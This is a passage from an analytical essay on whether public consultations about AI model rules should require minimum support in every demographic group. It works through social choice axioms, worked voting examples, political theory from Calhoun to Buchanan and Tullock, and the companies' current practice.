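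A floor that seems modest in one consultation may block nearly everything in another. For some of the survey respondents' statements, the Collective Intelligence Project reports the lowest agreement in any demographic group. At least 45% of every group agreed with one of the most broadly endorsed explanations, that humans should make decisions because humans are the ones affected. If the lowest rate was close to 45%, even this statement would fail a 50% floor, whereas the mental health objectives had over 90% support in every group in the United States. The samples and questions differ too much for this comparison to explain the gap. The survey is also not representative, because 67% of its participants were under 35 and all of them needed reliable internet access.

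### Current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project measured how well the company's Model Spec matched participants' preferences. A model used the Model Spec to rank the same answers that participants had ranked, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

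Average agreement would also be about 80% if a group making up a tenth of the participants agreed only half the time and everyone else agreed 83% of the time. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposed changes internally, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, existing product plans and risks that the data could not show, such as large-scale political manipulation. They therefore had good reason not to adopt every popular proposal automatically. A group floor would still allow such a review, since the developer need not adopt every proposal that meets it. But under a floor, OpenAI would also have to drop changes that its staff favoured and one group of participants did not.

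OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar division of roles. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, and the company says it is investing in collective alignment. However, the process as described gives no group outside OpenAI a veto.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct a model.

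Anthropic has kept similar control over its constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present *Claude's Constitution* as a description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude. They list several Claude models among the contributors and thank external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, criticises the arrangement because Anthropic still makes the decisions, while the document's thoroughness makes questions that should stay open to public debate look settled. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will gain any real authority to amend it.

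Both companies have supported experiments that measured agreement between groups without giving those groups a veto over the rules for their main models. OpenAI has raised the possibility of offering several sets of default behaviour that reflect different values. This could reduce the need for a single rule that every group accepts but would not remove it, because some rules, such as limits on help with weapons, protect people other than the user.

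## Which social choice axioms a group floor satisfies

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's votes into one decision. It evaluates voting rules using axioms, which are conditions that a rule must meet for every possible set of votes. Bachmann and colleagues argue that these axioms offer principled criteria for judging public control of AI. A group floor meets several standard axioms, but which others it fails depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are stipulated, the rule is not anonymous. Discovered groups preserve anonymity, but they allow votes on one proposal to change the outcome of another.

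### The rule and six axioms

The floor need not be the same for every group. If r(g, x) is group g's support rate for proposal x and f(g) > 0 is its floor, the rule is:

adopt x if and only if r(g, x) ≥ f(g) for every group g

If support in any group falls below that group's floor, the default stays in place. A group's floor is the same for every proposal. To keep the proofs short, we assume that everyone votes agree or disagree on every proposal.

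| Axiom | Requirement | Overall threshold | Floor with stipulated groups | Floor with discovered groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The rule adopts a proposal that everyone supports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Extra support never turns adoption into rejection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence | The verdict on a proposal depends only on the votes on that proposal | Yes | Yes | No |
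| Anonymity | Nothing changes if two people exchange ballots | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality | Reversing every vote reverses the decision | Only for simple majority | No | No |
| Consistency | If two separate electorates reach the same decision, so does the merged electorate | Yes | For adoption only | No |

With stipulated groups, the first three proofs are short. If everyone agrees with x, every group's rate is 100%, which meets any floor. An extra agree vote never lowers a group's rate, so it can't make a passing proposal fail. The Community Notes score lacks this property. Because the rates for x use only the votes on x, moderators can add or delete other statements without changing whether x passes.

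A group floor violates anonymity because the outcome can change when voters exchange ballots. A proposal with 62% support in both A (700 people) and B (300 people) passes a floor of 50%. If 37 supporters in B exchange ballots with 37 opponents in A, total support is still 620 out of 1,000, but support in B drops from 186 to 149, one short of half, and the proposal fails.

A group floor also violates neutrality, the equal treatment of proposal and default. Suppose everyone in A agrees with a proposal and everyone in B disagrees. The default stays because B is below its floor. If everyone reverses their vote, the default still stays, because A is now below its floor. This happens with any floors above zero, so no choice of levels makes the rule neutral. As a result, the same opinions can produce opposite results under different defaults. Suppose 90% of A and 25% of B want the AI to add a warning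 to all medical advice, and everyone else opposes this. If the developer's default is to leave warnings out, a 50% floor blocks the proposal to add them. If the default is to add them, the floor blocks the proposal to remove them, which has 10% support in A and 75% in B.

Overall thresholds above one half also favour the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that this can be justifiable, as when a jury presumes innocence. A developer's default does not automatically deserve the same presumption, since the developer may have chosen it without asking anyone.

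Consistency concerns what happens when organisers pool two consultations. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) states the axiom in the form Young used in 1974 to characterise a different voting rule. If two disjoint electorates both support a comparison, the combined electorate must support it too. A group floor meets this requirement for adoption but not for rejection. If at least half of group A agrees in each of two cities, at least half agrees in the two cities combined, and the same holds for B. For rejection, suppose each city has 100 members of A and 100 of B. In one city, 40 members of A and 90 of B agree, and in the other, 90 members of A and 40 of B. Both cities reject the proposal under a 50% floor. Together, 130 of 200 agree in each group, so the merged electorate adopts it with 65% support in both. A developer that runs the same consultation in two countries would have to decide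 beforehand whether to pool the votes.

### May's theorem and the theorem on thresholds

The best-known theorem about such axioms concerns majority rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a choice between two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the result, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

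- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity.
- Neutrality.
- Positive responsiveness: a change of votes in favour of an option never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour.

Of the four conditions in May's theorem, a group floor with stipulated groups satisfies universal domain and positive responsiveness, the latter because it is monotonic and never produces a tie. It fails anonymity and neutrality. An overall threshold of 60% fails only neutrality. The theorem implies that anyone who prefers a rule other than majority rule has to give up at least one of the four conditions, but it does not show that majority rule is the best rule.

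Dong and colleagues proved a similar theorem for lists of proposals in which any number may pass. They showed that a rule is an overall threshold if and only if it satisfies independence, equality, anonymity and approval monotonicity, which is the monotonicity in the table. Equality requires the rule to adopt both or neither of two proposals if every voter values them equally. The theorem does not require neutrality between a proposal and the default. A 90% threshold, for example, satisfies equality although it strongly favours the default.

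In the proof, independence makes the verdict on a proposal depend only on who approves of it, and anonymity then makes it depend only on how many approve. Monotonicity implies that if 600 approvals are enough, 601 are too, so there is a cut-off. Equality makes the cut-off the same for every proposal. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) had already used an independence axiom to characterise threshold rules where voters only approve or disapprove of each option.

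By this theorem, any rule that is not an overall threshold must violate at least one of the four axioms. A floor with stipulated groups violates only anonymity. It satisfies equality because two proposals with the same votes have the same rates of support in every group. Dong and colleagues do not conclude that thresholds are sufficient, and they develop a veto for minorities that does not require named groups.

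However, rules other than a group floor also satisfy the three remaining axioms. Without anonymity, the proof leads to a fixed list of winning coalitions, which are sets of people whose joint approval is enough to adopt any proposal. Under a group floor, a coalition wins if it contains enough people from every group. A dictatorship, where a coalition wins if it contains the dictator, also satisfies independence, equality and monotonicity. Anyone defending group floors therefore has to explain why giving up anonymity in this particular way is acceptable.

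### How much anonymity stipulated groups give up

Under a group floor, two members of the same group can still exchange ballots without changing the result. *Symmetric majority rules* (2015) studies this condition, which is weaker than full anonymity, as anonymity with respect to subcommittees. Many political systems satisfy at most this condition, and *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) observes that systems based on representation rarely satisfy full anonymity.

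*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with nine voters in three counties. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 favour policy A and voters 6 to 9 favour policy B. A wins because it has majorities in the counties {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, B wins, so the rule violates anonymity, even though no voter seems to have a privileged place in it.

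Bartholdi and colleagues capture this by calling a rule equitable if every voter has the same role. More exactly, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate must put one in the other's place and never change the result. In the county example, we can swap two whole counties. A group floor is equitable if all groups have the same size and the same floor, because whole groups can then swap places. With two groups of 500 people each, the rule is not anonymous, but everyone has the same influence.

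Groups of different sizes do create unequal influence. A standard measure, the Banzhaf index, is the chance that a person's vote decides the outcome when everyone votes at random. Suppose there are 100 people in one group and 900 in the other, with a floor of 50% in each. A member of the small group is decisive when two things happen together:

- Exactly 49 of the other 99 members agree, so that her vote decides whether the group meets its floor. The probability is 0.0796.
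- The large group meets its own floor. The probability is 0.513.

The product, 0.041, is the chance that a member of the small group is decisive. For a member of the large group, the chance is 0.0266 × 0.540 = 0.014, so the member of the small group is 2.8 times as likely to be decisive. Under a simple majority of all 1,000 people, everyone would have a chance of about 0.025. The floor therefore raises the influence of the small group's members by about 60% and lowers that of the others by about 40%. If the rule requires more than half of each group, a member of the small group is 3.2 times as likely to be decisive as a member of the large group.

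The ratio is close to three because the chance of casting the deciding vote within a group falls with the square root of the group's size, and the large group is nine times as big. Bartholdi and colleagues mention the Penrose method, which uses the same fact to give individuals in large and small states equal power. It weights each representative's vote by the square root of the population she represents. A group floor makes no such adjustment, since each group has one veto whatever its size.

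Random votes are a neutral benchmark and don't forecast how people will actually vote. If each member of the large group has a 70% chance of supporting a proposal and each member of the small group has a 50% chance, the large group is almost certain to meet its floor. A member of the small group then decides the outcome about 8% of the time, and a member of the large group almost never does. This inequality is greatest when the large group clearly supports a proposal and the small group is divided.

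It is open to dispute whether AI consultations should treat anonymity as binding. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that developers might give more weight to feedback from more experienced evaluators. That would justify giving experts more weight, but giving a minority more weight needs a different justification.

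### Discovered groups

Anonymity holds again when software finds the groups from the votes alone. If two people exchange their complete ballots, they also exchange places in the groups, and every group's support rate stays the same. Equality holds as well, because two proposals with identical votes have identical rates. By the theorem of Dong and colleagues, the rule must therefore violate independence or monotonicity, whichever clustering algorithm it uses, unless it always gives the same results as some threshold for overall support.

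An example with nine people shows both losses. They vote on a proposal x and on four other statements, y1, y2, z1 and z2.

| Bloc | People | x | y1 and y2 | z1 and z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Q | 2 | agree | agree | disagree |
| R | 2 | disagree | agree | disagree |
| S | 2 | disagree | disagree | agree |

The software sorts people into two groups using the criterion from k-means, a common clustering method. It counts agree as 1 and disagree as 0, and looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance between people's votes and their group's average. If a of the m people in a group agree with a statement, the group's votes on that statement add a(m − a)/m to the total.

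Putting P with S and Q with R gives a total of 4.60. In the first group, the statements x, z1 and z2 each add 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, and in the second, x adds 2 × 2/4 = 1. Putting P, Q and R together and leaving S alone gives 4.86. All other divisions give more than 5, so the software chooses the one with 4.60. Three of the five people in the first group and two of the four in the second support proposal x, so it passes a floor of 50%.

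| Votes | Total with P and S together, Q and R together | Total with P, Q and R together, S alone | Support for x in the chosen groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.60 | 4.86 | 60% and 50% | adopted |
| One member of R now agrees with x | 4.35 | 4.29 | 86% and 0% | rejected |
| One member of Q now disagrees with y2 (R as above) | 5.35 | 4.86 | 71% and 0% | rejected |

When a member of R switches her vote to support x, overall support rises from five people to six, but the rule now rejects x, which violates monotonicity. Her new vote makes Q and R more similar to P, so the software puts these three blocs together and leaves the two members of S in their own group, with a veto. In the last row, nobody changes a vote on x, but one changed vote on y2 has the same effect on the groups, which violates independence.

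Consistency fails too, even for adoption. The original nine people adopt x. Two more people who agree with x, disagree with z1 and z2, and each agree with a different one of the two y statements would form two groups of one and also adopt x. But if all eleven vote together, the software again leaves S alone, and the rule rejects x although seven of them support it.

With a thousand participants, a single vote will rarely change the opinion groups. Moderation is more likely to change them, because deleting a statement removes everyone's votes on it. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, moderators removed about three quarters of the statements. Different decisions about some of them could have changed the groups, and therefore the scores of statements on unrelated subjects.

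### Choosing among several proposals

So far, the rule has compared each proposal with the default. Organisers may also need to choose between rival proposals, such as three wordings of a rule on medical advice. They can apply a floor to each pair, so that x beats y if enough people in every group prefer x to y.

Majority preferences between pairs of options can form a cycle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one third of the voters rank three options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Every option loses to another, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

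Nakamura's number, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, measures how well a rule resists such cycles. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) defines it as the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, a winning coalition supports each result. A person who belonged to all three coalitions would have to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which no consistent ranking allows. A cycle of three options therefore needs three winning coalitions with no common member, so it cannot occur under a rule whose Nakamura number is four.

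For a rule that requires q out of n votes, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. In a group of 300, it is 3 if the rule requires 151 votes, 4 if it requires 225 and 5 if it requires 240. If the rule requires only 150 votes, the number is 2. If 150 people then prefer x to y and the other 150 prefer y to x, both sides are winning coalitions and each option beats the other. For choices between proposals, a floor should therefore require more than half.

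When groups do not overlap, the Nakamura number of the whole rule is the largest of the groups' own numbers. Freixas and Kurz prove that a rule made up of several requirements has a number at least as large as that of each requirement. With separate groups, it is also no larger than the largest of these, because each coalition's members can be chosen independently in each group. Suppose group A needs three coalitions to leave no common member and group B needs four. Four coalitions can then be chosen so that nobody in either group belongs to all of them, but any three would share a member of B. If people count in several groups at once, as when floors apply to both age and party, only the lower bound is certain.

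A uniform floor of 60% in every group has a Nakamura number of 3, the same as an overall threshold of 60% (apart from rounding in very small groups), so its worst case is no better. But cycles occur in fewer situations, because x can beat y only if it does so in every group. The whole rule can produce a cycle only if each group produces the same cycle by itself, in the same direction.

Suppose the 900 people in A are divided into equal thirds as in the example above, and all 100 people in B rank x first, y second and z third. Under overall majority rule, x beats y with 700 votes, y beats z with 700 and z beats x with 600, so there is a cycle. With a majority floor in each group, x still beats y and y still beats z, but z no longer beats x because everyone in B prefers x, so there is no cycle.

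The drawback is that neither x nor z beats the other. x is the only option that nothing beats, although 60% of the voters prefer z to it. If the organisers choose x because it is unbeaten, they choose the small group's favourite. They could break the tie another way, but the floor does not specify how.

Undecided pairs become more common as the number of groups grows. If everyone votes at random, a majority floor decides between two options only when a majority of every group prefers the same one. Ignoring ties, this leaves the pair undecided half the time with two groups and 94% of the time with five. Real groups agree more often than random ones. But if group A ranks the options x, y, z and group B ranks them z, y, x, every pair is undecided and the rule gives no guidance.

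### Rules that pass separately and conflict

Even without any comparison between proposals, a consultation can adopt rules that contradict each other. Consider three statements:

- The AI should treat 16-year-old users in the same way as adults.
- The AI should give adults cocktail recipes when they ask for them.
- The AI should not give 16-year-old users cocktail recipes.

Any two of these statements are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose that in every group, one third of the members reject only the last statement, one third reject only the one about adults, and one third reject only equal treatment. Each person's views are consistent. But each statement has two-thirds support in every group, so all three pass a floor of 60%, and no model can follow all three.

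Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is a problem in judgment aggregation, the study of combining individual opinions on logically connected issues (Grossi and Pigozzi, *Judgment Aggregation*, 2014). Conitzer and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining human input for AI can produce logically inconsistent conclusions of this kind.

A high enough floor stops three jointly inconsistent statements from all passing. Everyone with consistent views rejects at least one of the three, so within any group the three support rates add up to at most 200%, and the lowest is at most 66.7%. If one group has a floor above two thirds, the three statements cannot all pass. As with cycles, the conflict can arise only if every group is divided in a way that lets all the statements meet its floor. To prevent a conflict among m statements, the floor has to be above 1 − 1/m, which is 50% for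 two that contradict each other directly, 75% for four and 90% for ten.

In *Chain of Alignment*, the floor of 66% in every group was slightly too low to exclude a conflict among three objectives. The additional requirement of more than 75% support overall excluded conflicts among three or four. In Collective Constitutional AI, the cut-off of 0.723 on the product of two groups' support rates would exclude conflicts among six or fewer statements if everyone voted on every statement. In Polis, different people vote on different statements, so a conflict that small could still pass. Individuals may also hold inconsistent views, such as agreeing with all three statements about cocktails, and no floor can prevent a conflict that most voters in every group have endorsed.

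Organisers can deal with conflicts by going through the statements in order of support and leaving out any that contradict those already adopted. They can also ask for a vote on the complete list, as Konya and colleagues did with their policies for AI assistants. Both methods violate independence, because whether a statement is adopted then depends on which others are on the list. With the first method, the order of tied statements also matters. In the cocktail example, all three statements have equal support, so whoever breaks the tie decides whether 16-year-olds get recipes.

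## Arguments for and against a group veto, and how high to set the floor

Supporters of a group floor argue that some groups lose one vote after another, that votes do not record how much each voter has at stake, and that a rule imposed on everyone needs acceptance from every part of the public. They conclude that each group should be able to stop a proposal. Critics dispute all of these claims, and people who accept them can still disagree about how high the floor should be.

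### Groups that keep losing

The best-known version of the argument comes from John C. Calhoun, a former US vice president. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, Calhoun argued that the right to vote gives people control over their representatives but does not restrain the majority. Because people's interests differ, a law can hurt some of them without hurting everyone, so a majority can pass laws that look fair and general but enrich one part of the community at the expense of another. A model policy can have the same defect. For example, a rule that a chatbot should always answer in formal standard English applies to every user but disadvantages dialect speakers more than others.

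Calhoun's remedy, the concurrent majority, required consent from a majority within each interest that government action might "unequally and injuriously" affect (quoted in Rice 1991, *John C. Calhoun*). This amounts to a floor of just over 50% in each stipulated group. He expected groups that needed one another's consent to come to promote one another's interests.

Calhoun consistently defended the slaveholding states, which were a minority, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* notes. He believed that liberty inevitably rested on the subjection or slavery of others, according to *John C. Calhoun*, an introduction to the *Disquisition*. Enslaved people could not vote, so the concurrent majority gave them no veto over the laws that kept them enslaved. A group that holds a veto may use it to protect its power over others.

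McGann (2002) argues in *The tyranny of the super majority* that majority rule protects minorities better than any stricter rule. Under majority rule, a losing group can offer a deal to part of the winning side and form a new majority. It can also trade its votes on minor matters for support on matters it considers vital. Stricter rules make such deals harder because more people have to join them.

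In one of McGann's examples, eight voters form blocs of three, three and two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two blocs can pass it, so the smallest bloc has as much bargaining power as the others. If it needs six, the two larger blocs can pass it together, but the smallest bloc needs both of the others. A group floor would avoid this by giving the smallest bloc a veto. But an existing rule could then change only if all three blocs preferred the change. McGann calls this a tyranny of the status quo, in which whoever had influence when the existing rule came about gets their way. In an AI consultation, the developer is usually the one who had that influence.

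The protection McGann describes depends on bargaining, but participants in Polis cannot bargain because they only vote on separate statements. If the same 60% of participants agree on every question, the other 40% can lose every vote and have nothing to offer the majority. The claim about persistent losers is therefore more convincing for this kind of consultation than for a parliament.

However, McGann's point about the status quo applies to both. A veto helps a group only when it prefers the default to the proposal. Suppose speakers of a small language want the model to answer in their language, which it does not do by default. Their veto cannot get them this change, and under a group floor they also need support from every other group.

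McGann also argues that nobody can know for long what a veto will protect, because new technology and social habits change a law's effects even when its text stays the same. A group that vetoes a model policy knows even less, because the developer can rewrite the default without asking the group.

### Unequal stakes

Under one person, one vote, a vote counts the same whether the outcome will change the voter's life or hardly affect her. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) traces the tyranny of the majority to this feature. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. Her stake depends on how differently the options would affect her interests, so strong feelings alone don't give her a larger one.

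Their proposal also answers an objection based on political equality. Under a group floor, a member of a small group is more likely to cast the deciding vote than a member of a large one, which seems unfair if everyone is entitled to equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal respect requires equal power only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are unequal, equal power lets people with little at stake impose a great loss on people with much at stake.

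A weighted majority vote provably picks the option with the greater total benefit if each vote's weight equals the voter's stake and everyone votes according to her interests. The total can give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Organisers would need to know the size of each person's stake, and the vote would show whether that person stands to gain or lose.

A group floor, however, does not account for how much each group's members have at stake. A floor of 50% would block the earlier proposal, with 90% support in A and 25% in B, whatever the rule was about. A vote weighted by stakes would reject it only if each member of B had more than 3.7 times as much at stake as each member of A. That is plausible for a rule about how the model writes B's language, but much less so for a rule about how it cites sources.

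The same veto can stop a rule that protects another group. Suppose organisers divide participants by religion, and a proposal says that the AI should not write jokes about sacred figures. In one small religious minority, 95% support the proposal. Most people in every other group also support it, except among the non-religious, where only 40% do. A 50% floor lets the non-religious block the proposal, and the minority is left with the default. McGann points out that no rule can privilege every minority over every other minority.

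Supporters of a floor can reply that only the groups a proposal would harm should have a veto. Calhoun's definition already contains this limit. But somebody has to decide which groups those are, and a group that wants a veto has a reason to exaggerate the harm. The non-religious participants could also reasonably say that a ban on jokes restricts them.

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt distinguish limits on majorities that protect individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from supermajority rules, which protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. They favour a robust but minimal set of limits, which is hard to reconcile with a floor that applies to every proposal.

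### Acceptance by the losing side

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. A floor might help secure it, because no rule would take effect without a minimum of support in each group. But organisers may also secure it by changing how they reach and explain decisions.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 people in the United States. They voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Each then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote. Before seeing it, about half used a display that showed how strongly other people were likely to support the proposal, with recordings of those people describing relevant experiences. About half had also given an AI a long spoken interview about their lives and views.

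Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to comply among these people rose by 0.34, though this estimate is less certain, and their support for the policies did not measurably change. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and reacted more negatively to losing. If so, organisers who ask more of participants may find it harder to win the losers' consent.

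The experiment shows that people can come to trust a decision they dislike without changing their minds about the policy. It does not show whether a veto would work better, because nobody had one and the decisions had no real consequences. In follow-up interviews, some participants did not accept a bare majority as a reason. Participants asked for explanations, ways to revise proposals and a chance to vote again, all of which organisers could offer without a group floor.

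A floor also creates losers. When group B blocks the proposal that 70.5% of participants support, 705 people have to accept a default they voted to change. They may find that at least as hard as B's members would have found accepting the new rule.

### Balancing two costs

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), treats the choice of a voting rule as a balance between two costs. The first, external costs, is the harm a person expects from other people's decisions. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because she can then block anything that would harm her.

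The second is the burden of reaching agreement, which includes the value lost when good agreements are never made. It rises with the number of people who have to agree, and rises steeply near unanimity, because everyone's consent is then indispensable and each person can hold out for better terms. With a lower requirement, the others can turn to someone else.

The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. The table applies this to a group floor, with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

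| Floor in every group | Harm from unwanted rules | Cost of agreement | Sum | Sum if the harm is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 6 | 46 | 86 |
| 60% | 28 | 10 | 38 | 66 |
| 70% | 18 | 17 | 35 | 53 |
| 80% | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 4 | 60 | 64 | 68 |

The best floor here is 70%, or 80% if unwanted rules do twice as much harm. Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommend different rules for different kinds of decision, with near-unanimity where people could lose basic rights or property. Their analysis gives no special status to 50%. An organiser following it might set a higher floor for a rule about when a model reports users to the police than for one about its tone.

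They also compare the sum with the cost of making no collective decision, which for an AI model is the cost of living with the developer's default. If the default costs a participant 30 units, every floor in the first case is worse for her than the default. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock observe that if the cost of agreement were the only one, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule.

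The method has a serious limitation for group floors because Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a rule do not know which side they will be on later. They acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp divisions that produce predictable coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage from the start. People are most likely to want a group floor in such a society. A group that likes the default loses little when a proposal fails and would choose a high floor, while a group that wants change would choose a low one. The two costs help explain this disagreement, but they do not produce a level that both groups would accept.

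### Majority rule as a benchmark

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, concluded that simple majority rule makes a person least likely to see a proposal she supports fail or one she opposes pass. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved this mathematically. In a committee of five, a member gets her way 69% of the time under majority rule, 62.5% if a proposal needs four votes, and 53% if it needs all five. A stricter rule lets a minority block a proposal that the majority supports.

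The Rae-Taylor theorem assumes that each person is equally likely to vote yes or no and votes independently of the others. It also assumes that every issue matters equally to everyone, and that an unwanted rule is as bad as the failure of a wanted one.

If an unwanted rule is w times as bad as the failure of a wanted one, total harm is lowest when a proposal passes only if its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than w to one. The threshold is therefore w/(w + 1), or 67% if unwanted rules are twice as bad and 75% if they are three times as bad. Rae notes that conservatives would tend to give more weight to unwanted change. That weighting supports a higher overall threshold, but it has no bearing on how support should be spread across groups.

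An argument for a group floor depends on stakes or votes that differ by group. Schmitz and Tröger (2012) studied voters who are uncertain which option they will prefer and how strongly. They found that if people's gains and losses are independent of one another, majority voting is the best of the rules they considered. If gains and losses are correlated, other rules can sometimes be better for everyone, though the finding does not show that a floor is one of them. Members of a group with shared interests have correlated gains and losses, so the result favoring majority voting is least reliable where people propose floors.

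Stakes can also affect a vote through turnout, because when voting is voluntary and takes effort, people with more at stake vote more often. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that in large elections of this kind, majority rule maximises total welfare, while a two-thirds rule in effect gives one side's preferences four times as much weight as the other's. Organisers of AI consultations often pay a recruited sample to vote, so people with little at stake also take part. The results of these consultations reflect stakes less well than a voluntary election might. That is a reason to correct for stakes in some other way, though a floor set at the same level for every proposal does so only crudely.

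### How adoption falls as groups are added

The share of proposals adopted depends on the number of groups as well as the level of the floor. If each of five groups independently passes 80% of proposals, all five will pass about 33% of them (0.8⁵).

| Number of groups | Adopted if each group passes 80% | Adopted if each group passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
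| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |

Real groups are not independent. If they all pass the same 80% of proposals, 80% go through however many groups there are. If each of five groups blocks a different fifth of the proposals, none go through. Organisers therefore need to know how much the groups agree, for example from a pilot, before they can estimate the effect of a floor.

A small change in the floor can also decide whether a policy passes. The three policies for AI assistants from 2023 would all have met a floor of 70% and failed one of 80%, even before allowing for sampling error. Organisers who set the floor after seeing such results could choose which policies pass, so they should set it before the final vote.

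### The default and the developer's power

When a proposal fails, the developer's choice usually stands, so a strict floor can shift power from the majority to the developer. In the example with five independent groups, participants would decide 33 of 100 questions and the developer 67. If all participants voted as one group that passed 80% of proposals, the developer would decide 20.

The developer can keep its default without wide support if part of one group withholds support from every alternative. McGann describes a similar effect in the European Union, where the Council of Ministers needs unanimity or a qualified majority to act. This makes it hard for the Council to overturn rulings by the European Commission, which gives the Commission more power.

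Goodin and List argue in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003) that favouring a default is arbitrary unless the choice of default can be justified. A developer may be able to justify a default ban on helping with weapons, but it may have no comparable reason for its default on how often the model adds warnings to medical advice.

Goodin and List examine rules that hold the default to the same standard as any other option. In an AI consultation, participants would vote on the default too, and it would need to reach the floor in every group. They prove that no rule can combine a veto for minorities, equal treatment of both options and a decision whenever one option has more votes. In the earlier example of medical warnings, neither adding them nor leaving them out has 50% support in both groups, so the vote produces no decision. The model still has to answer medical questions, so the organisers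 need a fallback.

### Fallbacks after a failed vote

Organisers could hold a second vote with a lower floor, so that proposals that narrowly miss the first floor can still pass. With floors of 60% and then 50%, a proposal with the support of 95% of group A and 55% of group B fails the first vote and passes the second, while the one with 90% and 25% fails both. But supporters who expect a second vote have little reason to seek more than 50% in any group, which makes 50% the effective floor.

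Revising a rule and resubmitting it addresses the reasons for an objection. Members of B who reject warnings on all medical advice might accept them for questions about drug doses. But another round takes time and money, and a group with a veto may keep holding out for more. It may even block a change it prefers to the default because it fears that further changes will follow. McGann cites an experiment by Laing and Slotznick that confirmed this behaviour. Holding out takes coordination, though, which is harder for strangers voting online than for members of a committee.

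A time limit turns the veto into a delay. For example, a blocked proposal could take effect after six months if it has at least 60% support overall. B would have time to persuade others, but the proposal with 70.5% support would eventually pass over B's objection. A group that loses every vote would get no lasting protection. For urgent questions, even six months may be too long. Rae quotes Rousseau's view that the required majority should be smaller when a matter calls for speed.

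Letting users choose avoids the need for a single answer. Goodin and List suggest something similar for federations, where member states can decide questions that the federation leaves open. The proportionality principle of Brighouse and Fleurbaey also supports user choice, since it implies that a person should control decisions in which only she has a stake. Medical warnings are a good candidate, since users who dislike them could turn them off. Somebody would still have to choose the initial setting, which would apply to everyone who never changes it. User choice is unsuitable for rules that protect people other than the user. If a strict floor blocks such a rule and the organisers have no other fallback, the decision stays with the developer.

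## How the definition of groups changes the result

Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal, 70 of them agree, and the organiser requires at least 60% support in every group. If the groups are 50 women and 50 men, and 35 of each agree, support is 70% in both groups and the proposal passes. Now suppose the organiser divides the same people into 50 younger and 50 older participants. If 45 of the younger participants and 25 of the older ones agree, support is 90% and 50%, and the proposal fails. The votes are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the organiser divides people by gender or by age.

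### Splitting a group never raises the minimum

When an organiser splits a group into two parts, the group's support rate r is the average of the parts' rates, weighted by size:

r = (n1 × r1 + n2 × r2) / (n1 + n2)

When a group is split in two, its support rate cannot be below the lower of the two parts' rates, just as overall support cannot be below the lowest group rate. Splitting a group therefore lowers the minimum group support or leaves it unchanged. For example, the 50 older participants might consist of 30 who have retired, of whom 10 agree, and 20 who still work, of whom 15 agree. Splitting them lowers the minimum from 50% to 33%. Merging groups can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged.

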